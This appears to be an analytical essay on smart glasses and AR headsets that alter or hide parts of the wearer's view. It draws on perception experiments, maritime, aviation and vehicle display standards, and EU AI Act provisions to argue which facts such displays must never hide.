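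In two virtual reality experiments, something in each room moved while participants' backs were turned. Only one of the 77 participants definitely noticed. After the second experiment, the researchers told people about the change and asked what had moved. One person guessed that it might have been the door but wasn't sure, and added, "While in the virtual world, I thought everything was normal." A much wider field of view made no significant difference.

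Many participants sensed that something was odd. In the first experiment, they rated the statement "I felt like I was turning in circles" an average of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, but rated the statement that something had moved only 1. They had felt good evidence of the change but hadn't connected it with the doors. When 40 people later drew one of the rooms, 22 put the door where it had been when they came in, and only one put it where it had been when they walked out.

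These people had never seen the building before, had no reason to distrust it, and knew it was virtual. Wearers of a pass-through headset, by contrast, believe they are looking at their real surroundings, and software can exploit that belief. In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) gave 20 people a headset that first showed live camera video, then switched to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same surroundings, and later switched back. During the reconstruction, the software also manipulated what participants saw.

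None of the participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. The researchers then told participants that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the session, but the participants still couldn't detect the switch.

A reconstruction is made from earlier recordings, so it leaves out anything that has arrived since. If the pedestrian's glasses switched to a reconstruction of the street, the pavement, shops and parked cars could all look right, but the cyclist would be missing. A busy street would be far harder to reconstruct convincingly than a room, and 20 people is a small sample. If one wearer in seven would notice the switch, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 20 noticed. Even so, the result is a strong reason to treat "this picture is live" as a protected fact about the system itself.

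A pass-through headset may also make wearers less likely to notice a change by altering how they look around. In *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026), people who assembled blocks while wearing these headsets made fewer large head movements and shorter eye movements, and kept their gaze closer to the centre of the view. They also blinked more, which interrupted their vision more often. The study was about comfort and movement, and didn't measure whether any of these effects make people miss changes.

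Moving an object also seems to make people less likely to notice changes to their view. In *Inattentional Blindness in Virtual Reality Multisensory Tasks*, Keyvanara and Allison (2026) found that people who were moving an object in virtual reality were generally less sensitive to subtle shifts of the scene. Participants noticed larger shifts more readily when using only their gaze than when also using their hands.

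### Objects that were false from the start

In all these experiments, people could see the scene before it changed. But a traveller looking at a mistranslated sign has no earlier view to remember and can only judge whether the sign looks plausible.

In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope in that situation. They gave Apple Vision Pro headsets to 26 people aged 20 to 38 and told them the study was an evaluation of apps that help with everyday tasks. Each app gave real help but also showed something false.

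| Task | What was false | What the 26 people did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Virtual copies of three real blocks, which played an advertisement when touched | 22 took at least one copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Virtual objects that made a bin look like a flowerpot, a cup like a pen holder and a tray like a fruit basket | 22 gave up on the job that needed the bin, 17 on the cup and 7 on the tray |
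| Choosing between identical goods | Virtual logos, patterns and slogans | 22 or 23 let these influence their choice, depending on the product |
| Walking between the tables | A virtual wet-floor sign, folding table and stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these are the highest figures for each deception. The 100% figure includes four people who touched a virtual block only out of curiosity or to check it, and the fruit basket fooled just 27% of people.

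Some people recognised a deception and went along with it anyway. Of the 23 who walked around a virtual obstacle, three believed it was real and 20 knew it was virtual. Some of those 20 explained that it might be hiding something real or that a detour was little trouble. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean software can steer people with objects they know aren't real. Similarly, many of the shoppers recognised the patterns as virtual and still based their choices on them. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost".

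In the desk task, eleven people could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they assumed the whole flowerpot was virtual too and never considered that a real object might be underneath. An obviously virtual overlay can therefore hide a real object as well as a convincing overlay can. If the pedestrian's glasses decorated a concrete bollard with cartoon flowers, they might dismiss the bollard along with the flowers and walk into it.

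No participant's first explanation for the strange events was that someone was trying to deceive them for gain. When advertisements appeared in the block task, seven people blamed a bug, seven thought they were part of the experiment, and two suggested a commercial arrangement such as sponsorship. Wang and colleagues conclude that users do not think of a headset as something an attacker could use against them. That may be true, but the seven who suspected the experiment were right, because only the researchers were deceiving them.

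### From the laboratory to the street

A result of 22 out of 26 participants is compatible with a true rate from about two-thirds to 94%. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group without deceptions. This hardly matters for the walking task, because people don't usually detour around empty floor. It matters more for the shopping task, because the goods differed only in price and in what the headset added. Participants had little else to base a choice on, and they weren't spending their own money.

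The effect of trust is harder to account for, because people could be more or less trusting outside the laboratory. People in a laboratory assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and in the walking task an experimenter accompanied each participant. The cover story about evaluating apps also encouraged innocent explanations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone crossing a real road has more reason to be careful, but they may also trust a device that they bought from a well-known company and have used for months without trouble. In everyday life, a bug is also usually the best explanation for something odd.

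Wang and colleagues' participants also spent only about 25 minutes on the tasks, and people would have more chances to notice something over a longer period. A wearer with an independent 11% chance of noticing each alteration would have a 69% chance of noticing at least one of ten. This could expose a company that routinely altered what its customers saw, especially if thousands of them passed the same altered sign and told each other what they had seen. It would do little to protect a pedestrian whose glasses hid one cyclist for four seconds.

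People would probably also notice more changes in places they know well. Someone whose headset hid a door in their own kitchen would soon find out, at the latest when they walked through the doorway. In Wang and colleagues' study, touch was the most reliable check, and some participants who discovered one disguise on the desk could work out the others. But a visitor to a foreign city doesn't know what the street should look like, and people can't use touch to check for a cyclist.

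Warnings help most when they specify where to look. People easily found changes in photographs when the object was named, but telling people about a manipulation didn't help them detect the switch to a reconstructed room. A general notice that "this device may alter your view" is more like the warning about a manipulation. It also requires constant suspicion, which one of Wang and colleagues' participants found tiring within a single session.

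A maker therefore can't take a lack of complaints or good reviews as evidence that its glasses don't alter or hide important facts. Participants rated the shopping and walking apps about 80 out of 100 for usability, compared with about 70 for the other two, whose deceptions interfered with the task.

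## What ships' charts, cockpits and cars may not hide

Users often can't tell that a display has hidden something, so regulators in a few industries have decided in advance what it must show. The clearest example is in shipping, where many ships now navigate with an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), a computer that draws an official chart on a screen and plots the ship's position on it. A paper chart's contents are fixed once it is printed, but an ECDIS holds more than a screen can show legibly, so officers switch some layers off. Without some limit, they could hide a rock in the ship's path.

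The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets that limit in IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), also known as resolution MSC.530(106). The standard divides the contents of the chart into three categories:

- The display base has seven items, which stay on the screen permanently.
- The standard display adds nine more, including buoys, the boundaries of channels, and prohibited areas. Officers can remove these.
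- All other information, such as individual depth readings, submarine cables and place names, appears when an officer asks for it.

Adding and removing information should be easy, but it should not be possible to remove anything in the display base.

### The seven permanent items

IMO lists the items without giving a reason for each, so the reasons in this table are inferences.

| Item | Likely reason for protecting it |
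|---|---|
| Coastline at high water | Land is a danger at any tide, and officers can compare its shape with the radar picture and the view from the bridge |
| The ship's safety contour | This line separates water that is deep enough for the ship from water that may not be |
| Isolated underwater dangers that are shallower than the safety contour but lie in otherwise safe water | An officer who relied on the contour alone would hit them |
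| Other isolated dangers in safe water, such as fixed structures and overhead wires | A ship can have plenty of water beneath it and still hit something above the surface |
| Scale, range and north arrow | Nobody can judge distance or direction on the chart without them |
| Units of depth and height | A depth of 10 is about 3 metres if the unit is feet and 18 metres if it is fathoms |
| Display mode | An officer could misread the chart without knowing, for example, whether north is at the top |

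Four of the items describe the sea and three describe the display. The display items take up little space, but the other four are hard to interpret without them.

The safety contour is a depth line that the officer selects from those on the chart. If the officer doesn't select one, the system uses 30 metres. If the displayed chart has no line at the selected depth, the system uses the next deeper line and tells the officer. For example, if a ship needs 12 metres of water and the chart has lines at 10, 20 and 30 metres, the system draws the safety contour at 20 metres. This keeps the ship safe but makes some usable water look dangerous.

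The officer chooses the safety contour, and so partly decides what the display base protects. A rule that keeps the contour on the screen can't help much if the contour is in the wrong place. In 2011 the *CSL Thames* ran aground in the Sound of Mull, in Scotland. Its safety contour was wrong for its draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, according to a joint study of ECDIS by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board. The audible alarm was also off, and the officer on watch had turned towards shallow water to avoid another vessel and wasn't monitoring the ECDIS.

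The list also leaves out other ships, because it covers only what is on the chart. Other ships' positions come from radar and radio signals, and an officer can remove this information from the ECDIS with a single action. That makes sense on a bridge, where the officer has a separate radar display and windows. But a list drawn up the same way for our pedestrian's street would protect the kerb and the bollards and leave out the cyclist.

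### A minimum that is not enough

IMO states that the display base "is not intended to be sufficient for safe navigation". A ship whose display showed only those seven items could avoid every charted rock and still enter a prohibited area or take the wrong side of a channel. IMO intends officers to use at least the standard display when they plan or follow a route. The list of items that must never disappear is therefore much shorter than the list of what people need, and IMO relies on other rules to cover the rest.

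One of these rules lets the officer bring back the standard display at any time with a single action. Another requires a sign to stay on the screen if the officer has removed any category of information from that display. The officer can then call up a list of the missing categories. This sign should be more useful than a general warning that the display may be incomplete, because it appears only when something is missing and the officer can find out what it is.

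The sign matters even more after a power cut, because the system returns to the last manually selected settings rather than the standard display. This saves an officer from setting everything up again in an emergency, but it could also leave the officer with a display that a colleague stripped down hours earlier.

The standard also deals, at least in part, with changing facts, covering them and adding false ones. Nobody should be able to alter the official chart data. Information from other sources may appear on top of the chart, but it must not degrade the chart, and officers must be able to tell the two apart. These rules would be harder to apply to a pass-through headset, where the real scene is on the screen too.

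IMO adopted the standard on 7 November 2022 and recommends that governments require it for equipment installed from 1 January 2029. Equipment installed between the start of 2026 and the end of 2028 can meet either this standard or the previous one, and older equipment can keep following the standards of its time, so ships will use systems built to different rules for many years. The display base predates the standard, and accident investigators were discussing it in 2015.

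### The reef that vanished when the crew zoomed out

On 29 November 2014, the yacht *Vestas Wind* hit a reef about 240 nautical miles north-east of Mauritius during a round-the-world race. All nine people on board survived, some with minor injuries. The reef is part of the Cargados Carajos Shoals, which stretch about 36 nautical miles from north to south and have been on charts since the 17th century. The yacht's electronic chart included the reef, but the crew had not zoomed in far enough to see it.

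The race organisers asked three experienced sailors to investigate. Their *Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind* (Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley, 2015) found that the yacht was using a commercial chart, which didn't have to follow IMO's rules for ECDIS. At most zoom levels, this chart left out the reef and islands and showed the shoals as a blue patch with five depth readings, the shallowest 20 metres. The navigator and the skipper looked at the area several times in the days before the accident and concluded that the water was at least 40 metres deep, more than enough for their yacht, which needed about five.

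The software also made the reef harder to find. The detailed data appeared only if the user moved to the area it covered before zooming in, not if they zoomed in nearby and then scrolled across. Only one of the yacht's two main computers could show the detailed charts at a time, and on the watch before the accident the skipper checked the other one.

The error on the screen also affected how the crew interpreted the real sea. The people on deck saw disturbed water ahead about 23 seconds before the yacht struck, but they weren't alarmed because they had been told to expect rough water over an underwater mountain. A person who can still see the raw view may therefore misread it if the display has already given them a false explanation for it.

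Oxenbould and colleagues blame both the chart and the way the crew used it. A line on the screen marked where more detailed data was available, and most of the other navigators in the race had investigated this line or the blue patch. The crew's navigator also didn't check the paper charts on board for dangers. However, the race had some of the best ocean navigators in the world, and most of those who zoomed in were surprised by what they found. A chart that relies on users to zoom in every time is a poor safeguard for less expert navigators.

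IMO's rules would probably have helped. Oxenbould and colleagues report the claim that reefs and islands on official electronic charts can't disappear at any zoom level because they are part of the display base, but don't say they tested it. The safety contour rule would also have applied. If the zoomed-out chart had contained no depth line between the yacht's safety contour and 200 metres, an ECDIS would have drawn the contour at 200 metres and marked the whole area as potentially unsafe.

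This protection still depends on what the chart's makers include at each scale. They can give a feature a minimum scale, so that it disappears when the user zooms out further. Under IMO's standard, an ECDIS must tell the officer when this has hidden information, but only at the ship's own position. An officer planning a route across a distant reef, or sailing towards one, may get no notice.

A British standard for smaller vessels, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Small Vessel ECS Performance Standard (SV-ECS)* (2025), includes the same seven items in the display base but calls for a notice whenever the user has zoomed out so far that information may have disappeared anywhere on the chart, not only at the ship's position. One action should return the chart to its original scale. When the user activates the standard display, the system must also switch to the largest scale available for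 the area. These changes address the *Vestas Wind* problem more directly. But people zoom out whenever they want an overview, so they may see the notice often enough to start ignoring it.

As another safeguard, IMO requires an ECDIS to use the most detailed data it has, whatever the zoom level, when it checks whether a ship is about to cross its safety contour. The system can then warn about a reef that isn't on the screen. One of the programs on *Vestas Wind* had a similar alarm based on charted depths, but the crew hadn't switched it on.

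### What permanent items and alarms cost

Every permanent item takes up space that something else could use. DMAIB and its British partner, which interviewed officers and watched them at work, describe one item that seems not to justify the space. While a ship follows a route, the ECDIS constantly displays the ship's latitude and longitude. Officers can't remove these figures, even though they hardly ever use them and can get them with the cursor.

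This complaint shows that a screen can fill up with permanent items from outside the official list. It doesn't show that any of the seven items in the display base should be removed, because latitude and longitude are not among them. IMO allows the chart area to be as small as 27 centimetres square, and many officers found the screens too small. One chief officer complained that data took up half of the screen and wanted it cut to a tenth.

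However, how often people use an item is a poor measure of whether to protect it. Officers might need an overhead-wire symbol once in a career. The better argument against protecting latitude and longitude is that an officer who wants them can easily get them another way. That argument doesn't apply to the wire, because an officer who doesn't know it is there has no reason to look it up.

Officers complained more about alarms. In a 2019 survey that DMAIB quotes, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them because the alarms kept sounding for no apparent reason. Some officers in DMAIB's own study avoided setting the limits that trigger alarms, and others physically disabled the sounders. The most common problem for planners was getting the safety contour to separate safe water from unsafe water. Where a chart has few depth lines, the cautious rule of using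 the next deeper one can mark a whole harbour approach as dangerous. Some officers responded by ignoring the contour altogether, so it no longer protected them even though it stayed on the screen as the rules required.

DMAIB concludes that IMO should set goals for these systems and prescribe fewer features, partly to avoid the problems that mandatory features cause. This is persuasive for alarms, because an alarm that helps a lone officer at night can be a dangerous distraction in a busy channel. It is less persuasive for the display base, because an inspector can easily check whether a coastline is on the screen, but whether "the display supports safe navigation" is much more open to dispute. The study also predates the 2022 standard, so its criticisms concern systems built to earlier rules.

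### Cockpit readings that may disappear and return

Aviation rules allow some facts to disappear from the screen as long as they come back in time. But under section 25.1333 of the American airworthiness rules for large aircraft, one display of the information essential to safe flight must remain available, without any action by the pilots, after any failure that the manufacturer can't show to be extremely improbable. This information includes attitude (the aircraft's tilt), direction, airspeed and altitude.

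Other readings, including many from the engines, matter only some of the time. *Electronic Flight Displays*, an advisory circular that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2014, describes when a manufacturer may leave such a reading off the screen. The reading must be one that pilots don't need continuously for safety in normal flight. It must return by itself in any phase of flight that requires it, and whenever its value becomes abnormal. Pilots must also be able to call it up themselves, and its return must not clutter the screen too much.

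This approach suits facts that are usually uninteresting but occasionally urgent. A cockpit display can leave out the oil pressure while it is normal and show it when it falls, much as the pedestrian's glasses could leave a cyclist unmarked until the cyclist was on a collision course. Showing such facts only when they matter keeps the screen clearer than showing them all the time.

The approach also relies more on the sensors. A pilot may notice when a reading that is always on the screen freezes or disappears, but if the reading is normally hidden, a failed sensor can look the same as a healthy engine. Under the circular, manufacturers are therefore expected to analyse what would happen if a reading failed to appear when needed. For glasses, the equivalent analysis would cover how often the recogniser misses an approaching cyclist, which would be much harder to establish than the reliability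 of an oil-pressure sensor.

### What cars may add to the windshield

Drivers see the road through the glass, so a display doesn't need to show it but must not cover it. UN Regulation No. 125, on the driver's forward view, has therefore mainly limited what carmakers may add to that view. Regulators call a system that projects information into it a field of vision assistant. They voted to add rules on these systems in November 2021, with 36 countries in favour and one abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R125* (2021), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

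A summary from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT's *視界アシスタント（FVA）情報に関する要件について（UN-R125）* (2022), explains that the aim is to block as little of the driver's view as possible. While someone is driving, the system may show only four kinds of information:

- warnings about dangerous traffic situations, such as oncoming vehicles when the driver is turning
- warnings about vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists
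- information that helps the driver keep a safe distance from things around the car, including speed-limit changes and help with changing lanes
- relevant road information, such as pedestrian crossings and navigation.

The driver must be able to adjust the brightness and switch the projection off easily. Other content may appear until the driver releases the parking gear and brake, or at any time in a defined area low on the windshield.

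If the same rules applied to the pedestrian's glasses, they could keep showing the line to the hotel, but the restaurant ratings would have to stay hidden until the pedestrian stopped. This would remove a lot of distraction without requiring the software to recognise anything in the street. But it wouldn't guarantee that the pedestrian noticed the cyclist. The regulation permits warnings about cyclists, but MLIT's summary doesn't mention a duty to provide them.

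Useful information can also block the view, since a line of directions could cover a brake light as easily as the text messages did in the Virginia driving experiment. The 2021 regulatory changes also define obstruction and set out how to evaluate it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distraction is harder to measure, and it still concerned governments and interface design specialists when regulators met in October 2023, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Field of Vision Assistant* records.

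Regulators have since given field of vision assistants their own regulation, No. 176, which came into force on 23 June 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). Regulation No. 125 still covers the driver's forward view.

The off switch may be the most valuable part of the car rules, because it leaves the driver with an unaltered view of the road. A ship's officer who switches off the ECDIS loses the chart, so IMO also requires a backup. A person who switched off a pass-through headset while wearing it would lose sight of the street.

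### What these rules take for granted

All three sets of rules depend on the designer knowing what the user is trying to do. The display base makes sense because ships need to avoid running aground. This dependence is clearest in the car rules, which relax when the car is parked. A proposed change to Regulation No. 176 would also lift its requirements while an automated system is driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R176*. But someone wearing smart glasses might cross a road, read a menu and look for a friend within five minutes, and the software has no equivalent of a parking brake to signal when one task ends and the next begins.

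The rules also assume users have had training. Ships' officers typically take a 40-hour course on ECDIS and then learn the model on their own ship, and pilots train for much longer. Even so, DMAIB found that most officers had little in-depth understanding of how to adjust the system. Some who planned routes didn't know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth, a separate setting that highlights shallow depth readings. Drivers have a licence but usually no training on the display, which may be one reason the car rules limit its content so strictly. People can start using smart glasses the day they buy them, without any training.

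The rules for ships depend on a database of official charts, which governments issue or authorise others to issue, so an inspector can compare the screen with the chart. Even these charts have gaps. Hydrographers had surveyed the Cargados Carajos Shoals well, but the official charts rated the surrounding ocean as an area where positions may be wrong by more than 500 metres and large depth errors are likely. The display base can only keep a danger on the screen if someone has charted it. There is no official record of where cyclists are, so the glasses would have to rely on a recogniser to find them, and an inspector would have nothing official to compare with its results.

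Finally, the rules are written as if software stays much the same after approval. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency wants manufacturers to prevent users from changing the software on small vessels, and requires them to declare that their products comply. Even a planned update, the new official set of chart symbols that arrived in 2017, slowed some older ECDIS models so badly that operators had to replace them, according to DMAIB. That update changed how systems drew a known list of objects. An AI model that determines what to label, translate or remove in each scene could pass an inspection on one street and then hide a cyclist on another, even if nobody had changed the software.

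## Choosing which facts to protect, and who decides

Unlike a ship's chart display, smart glasses have no single purpose that determines which facts to protect. Protecting every fact that could ever matter would rule out most of what people buy the glasses for. The designer therefore needs tests that don't require knowing what the wearer is doing.

### Five tests for a fact

- How serious is the harm if the fact doesn't reach the person?
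- Would the person still have time to recover after finding out?
- Could they learn the fact another way, and would they have a reason to look?
- Would the harm fall on someone who didn't choose the system?
- How much would protecting the fact clutter the view?

Whether a person can recover from a hidden fact depends on how long it stays hidden. The cyclist reaches the pedestrian in 3.6 seconds, so if the pedestrian needs 1.5 seconds to notice and stop, the glasses can hide the cyclist for at most 2.1 seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable. A diner with a nut allergy has several minutes to discover that a translated menu left out the nuts, but must do so before the first bite. Someone misled by a restaurant rating can leave after finding out.

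None of these tests works alone. Severity alone would protect almost every fact, since even the small print on a medicine box could save a life. If the third test were only whether another source existed, it would leave out the cyclist because the pedestrian could always take the glasses off, even though someone who sees an empty street has no reason to.

It seems better to apply the tests in order than to add up points for each, because adding points would bring back the problem of the eleven posters that outweighed a cyclist. A fact belongs on the list if missing it could cause serious harm and the person probably wouldn't find out in time. When the harm would fall on others, a less serious harm should be enough, because those people never agreed to the risk and can't change the settings. The clutter test comes last and determines whether the system adds a mark or just leaves the fact visible.

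The tests match the ships' display base on overhead wires and latitude and longitude, but this supports the tests only mildly because the third one comes from the same reasoning about charts.

The tests also don't account for how likely a harm is. This hardly affects a rule against hiding things, since leaving a rare danger in view has little downside, but it is a serious problem for a rule that requires warnings, because a system that warned about every unlikely danger would be warning constantly.

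### Seven candidates

| Candidate | How it fares | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Moving hazards | Serious harm, with seconds to recover | Never cover or remove them; add a mark only when a collision looks likely |
| Exits and warning signs | Rarely needed, but nobody has time to search for an exit in a fire | Never cover or remove them; keep the meaning if the words change |
| The presence of other people | The harm may fall on them | Keep their position and movement visible |
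| The system's state and faults | A wearer can't tell a frozen or reconstructed view from a live one | Warn when the view isn't live or a sensor has failed |
| Which content is synthetic | Matters when someone might act on it as if it were real | Give realistic additions a distinct look |
| The fact that something has been removed | Leaves nothing for the wearer to investigate | Show a small sign while anything is missing, with a list on request |
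| The control that stops the system | The wearer's last resort if other protections fail | Keep it in the same place and always within reach |

The first three candidates are facts about the world, so protecting them depends partly on a recogniser. The other four are facts about the system, whose software can record everything it draws or removes. It doesn't have to identify a cyclist to report that it has painted over part of the street. A maker can therefore promise more about these four, although the software may still miss some of its own faults.

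Synthetic and removed content need different treatment because a wearer can point at a flowerpot they suspect is virtual and ask about it, but can't point at an object that has been removed from view. Covering an object should count as removing it, even if the cover is an obvious cartoon, since virtual flowers hid a real bin from people who knew the flowers were fake.

The stop control is on the list partly because a company may prefer that people don't find it. *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes dark patterns, interface designs that benefit the system instead of the user. In one example, an app keeps users on its default settings by placing the menu behind them or behind a physical object. On a pass-through headset, the stop control must also switch to plain camera video, because a black screen would be worse than the overlay.

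Some facts matter only for particular tasks, such as allergens when someone is reading a menu. The software could guess the task and protect more facts, but it shouldn't protect fewer because of a guess. If it wrongly decided that a pedestrian was sitting in a café, it could stop protecting their view of a cyclist. Removing a protection should require a more reliable signal, such as a car's parking brake being on.

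### Hard cases

Advertisements fail nearly every test for protection, so wearers should be free to hide them. Advertisers would lose some money, as they already do when people look at their phones. But a billboard may block the view of a corner, so the glasses could replace the poster with a plain panel to let the wearer know the view is blocked. The software might also mistake a notice about a missing child for an advertisement. A list of hidden posters would let the wearer check later, though probably few people would.

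Blurring strangers protects their privacy while still showing that a person is there. But a face also shows whether a driver has seen the pedestrian or whether someone on a bench needs help. A system could blur the features that identify someone while preserving the direction of their head and eyes, but a deaf wearer who reads lips would also need to see the mouth. Protecting one person's privacy can therefore prevent another from following a conversation, and no list drawn up in advance will settle every such conflict.

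Who asked for the removal matters a lot when the sight is distressing. Someone who survived a car crash may have good reason to avoid seeing another one. Without the glasses, they could look away, but they would still know something was there. If the glasses erase the scene, an injured person may lose the only passer-by who could have called an ambulance. Reducing the scene to grey outlines would spare the wearer most of the detail and leave the people in it visible. The same approach suits someone who is afraid of dogs, since a moving dog can be a hazard they need to see.

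For people with sensory overload, glasses that remove visual noise may make hazards easier to notice, so the filtered view could be safer than the raw one. Someone who finds a busy street unbearable may realistically have to choose between a filtered street and staying at home. A rule that required every sign and passer-by to appear at full strength would exclude them. A better rule would let the glasses dim everything, including hazards, as long as the individual wearer could still detect the hazards. The maker would need to test this with people who have sensory overload, because results from other users may not apply to them.

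Translation has to change a sign's words to preserve the fact, so the rule should protect the meaning a local reader would take from the sign. The glasses can leave the sign's shape, colour, symbols and numbers untouched and put the translation beside the original rather than over it. A traveller would then have some evidence of a mistake if, for example, the translation beside a red triangle read "Welcome".

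### The wearer, the platform and everyone else

Wearers know things about their own needs that nobody else does. After doing tasks with different numbers of irrelevant objects around them, participants told Zhang and colleagues that removal of these objects should be selective, adapt to the context and stay under the user's control. They also wanted to keep some irrelevant objects because they gave context, helped them keep their bearings or had personal meaning. People also already take similar risks. A pedestrian wearing noise-cancelling headphones may not hear a bicycle bell, and most people would leave that choice to the pedestrian.

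Filtering vision differs from wearing headphones because people can tell that headphones are blocking sound, but an edited street looks complete. Someone who chose to "hide clutter" at home last month didn't choose to hide a cyclist on the street today, and the cyclist could also get hurt. Wearers therefore have the strongest claim to decide what to hide when the choice affects only them and they can undo it. It is harder to say whether adults should be able to give up a protection for their own safety, but allowing it for a limited time in a low-risk situation, such as sitting on a train, seems a reasonable compromise.

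The platform is best placed to apply a list of protected facts, since it controls what reaches the display and can learn from faults across all its users. But it also has a conflict of interest, because a company that sold virtual advertisements would have a reason to classify real ones as clutter. Wearers and outsiders should at least be able to read the platform's list and see when it changes.

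People other than the wearer also have an interest in what the glasses show, although they can't see it. Visitors have played Pokémon GO, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real locations, at the 9/11 Memorial in New York. The Auschwitz Memorial and the Holocaust museum in Washington asked for the game to be unplayable at their sites. In *SpaceMediator*, Claramunt, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues tested 15 augmented-reality phone apps and found that none let the people responsible for a place limit what the app did there.

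They then built a similar game with virtual foxes and spiders, in which both players and "space owners" could write policies. A policy could list either what was forbidden or the only things allowed. Forty people, half of them with a background in computer science, each wrote four policies from descriptions, including one that blocked spiders on a university campus. Afterwards 35 of the 40 agreed with regulating such apps in sensitive places, and 33 said they would restrict content themselves.

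These figures probably overstate public support, because the participants had just heard a 15-minute introduction to the dangers of unregulated apps. The rules covered only what the game added and who could play, so nobody had to decide which real objects must stay visible. Claramunt and colleagues also assume that someone has already settled who owns each space, which is difficult to do for a public pavement.

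If space owners do get a say, it should cover only what the AI adds to the view. The managers of a memorial can reasonably ask that no cartoon animals appear among the graves. But if owners could also ask for removals, a city could hide its homeless residents and a shopkeeper could hide a protest outside the shop.

Regulators can bind every platform at once and represent people who never bought the glasses, but they are slow. The ship display standard that IMO adopted in 2022 does not become mandatory for new equipment until 2029, and smart glasses may change completely in that much time. This is a reason for regulators to protect a short list of facts that will probably stay important, such as moving hazards and the stop control, and to leave most other choices to wearers.

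### Rosenberg's proposals

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2025), Louis Rosenberg, who built an early augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in 1992, worries mainly about advertisers. He compares the danger to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. AI glasses could similarly try to persuade someone, read the reaction in their face, eyes or pulse, change tactics and try again.

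In his example, a man in a coffeehouse wants a new car. While he looks away, his glasses add a realistic couple at the next table, who start discussing how much they like their car. When he pays more attention to their remarks about the engine, they say more about performance. He never learns that a carmaker paid for the conversation.

Rosenberg wants regulators to:

- ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasion
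- require promotional additions to look different from real things, for example by glowing or shimmering
- require virtual salespeople to look distinct from human staff, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor
- stop platforms from keeping records of users' behaviour, and limit their use of emotional data
- ban virtual characters that copy the user's own face, voice or gestures
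- closely regulate "reality-masking", such as drawing a construction fence in front of a homeless encampment.

The chapter is an argument and reports no new experiment on persuasion, so it can't show how well such a loop would work. Its case for distinct-looking promotions fits the evidence that people mistake virtual objects for real ones. However, most of the people who detoured around virtual obstacles in the Vision Pro experiment already knew the obstacles were virtual. A wearer would know from a shimmer that the construction fence was fake, but not that people were living behind it. Most of the proposals concern persuasion, so they would do little about a bug that hid a cyclist.

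### What the EU AI Act covers

Two parts of the European Union's AI Act come closest to regulating altered views. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice breaks that ban only if it meets four conditions:

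- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even without intent to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission wants it read narrowly because the penalties are so high. The virtual couple in the coffeehouse would meet the second condition and perhaps the third, but buying a car you like is hardly significant harm. An accidental deletion would probably fail the second condition,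 even if it caused serious harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A company that sold glasses with an app for "undressing" passers-by would presumably break the first ban. A private wearer might not, because the AI Act's duties on users exclude purely personal activity, although other laws could still apply.

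Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on its output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Businesses and public bodies that use AI to make deep fakes must tell viewers that the content is artificial, in a way they can perceive without special tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count augmented reality as video. The guidelines are non-binding, but they show how regulators are likely to treat different kinds of alteration.

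| What the system does | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks or selects existing content | No mark needed |
| Adds short labels or single words | No mark needed |
| Translates text or blurs faces | No mark needed, as a minor alteration |
| Summarises text | Mark needed |
| Removes or inserts an object or person in a way that changes the meaning | Mark needed |

The coffeehouse couple would probably count as a deep fake, since the definition includes realistic people who don't exist. The business behind them would have to disclose that they were artificial, so European law already contains part of what Rosenberg wants. But Article 50 doesn't require the business to name the sponsor, and it covers only content that AI generates or manipulates. His rule would also apply to a fake product that an artist modelled by hand.

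Software can read the marks, but they would rarely help someone wearing glasses, who sees no sign of them unless a detection tool displays the result. Content that people consume immediately and nobody records may not need a mark if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that the content is artificial. The European Commission accepts a notice covering the whole session as a way to tell them. A general notice like this didn't help people detect the switch to a reconstructed room.

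The guidelines also give removing a passer-by as an example of a background edit that may be too minor to create a deep fake. That makes sense for a holiday photo, where the only concern is whether it misleads viewers. But if a device removes a passer-by from the wearer's view of a live street, the wearer could walk into that person.

Stricter rules for high-risk AI are unlikely to fill the gap. Under the amended Act, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This could include software that edits a pedestrian's view. But for the system to be high-risk, the product must also need an outside safety assessment under certain other EU laws, and an assessment that concerns only the product's use of radio doesn't count.

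If the glasses painted over the cyclist along with a poster, Article 5 would probably not apply, and Article 50 would at most require an invisible mark in the video. Neither article requires the glasses to show the cyclist. Product-safety and liability laws also apply alongside the AI Act, and the cyclist might be able to claim compensation under them after the collision.

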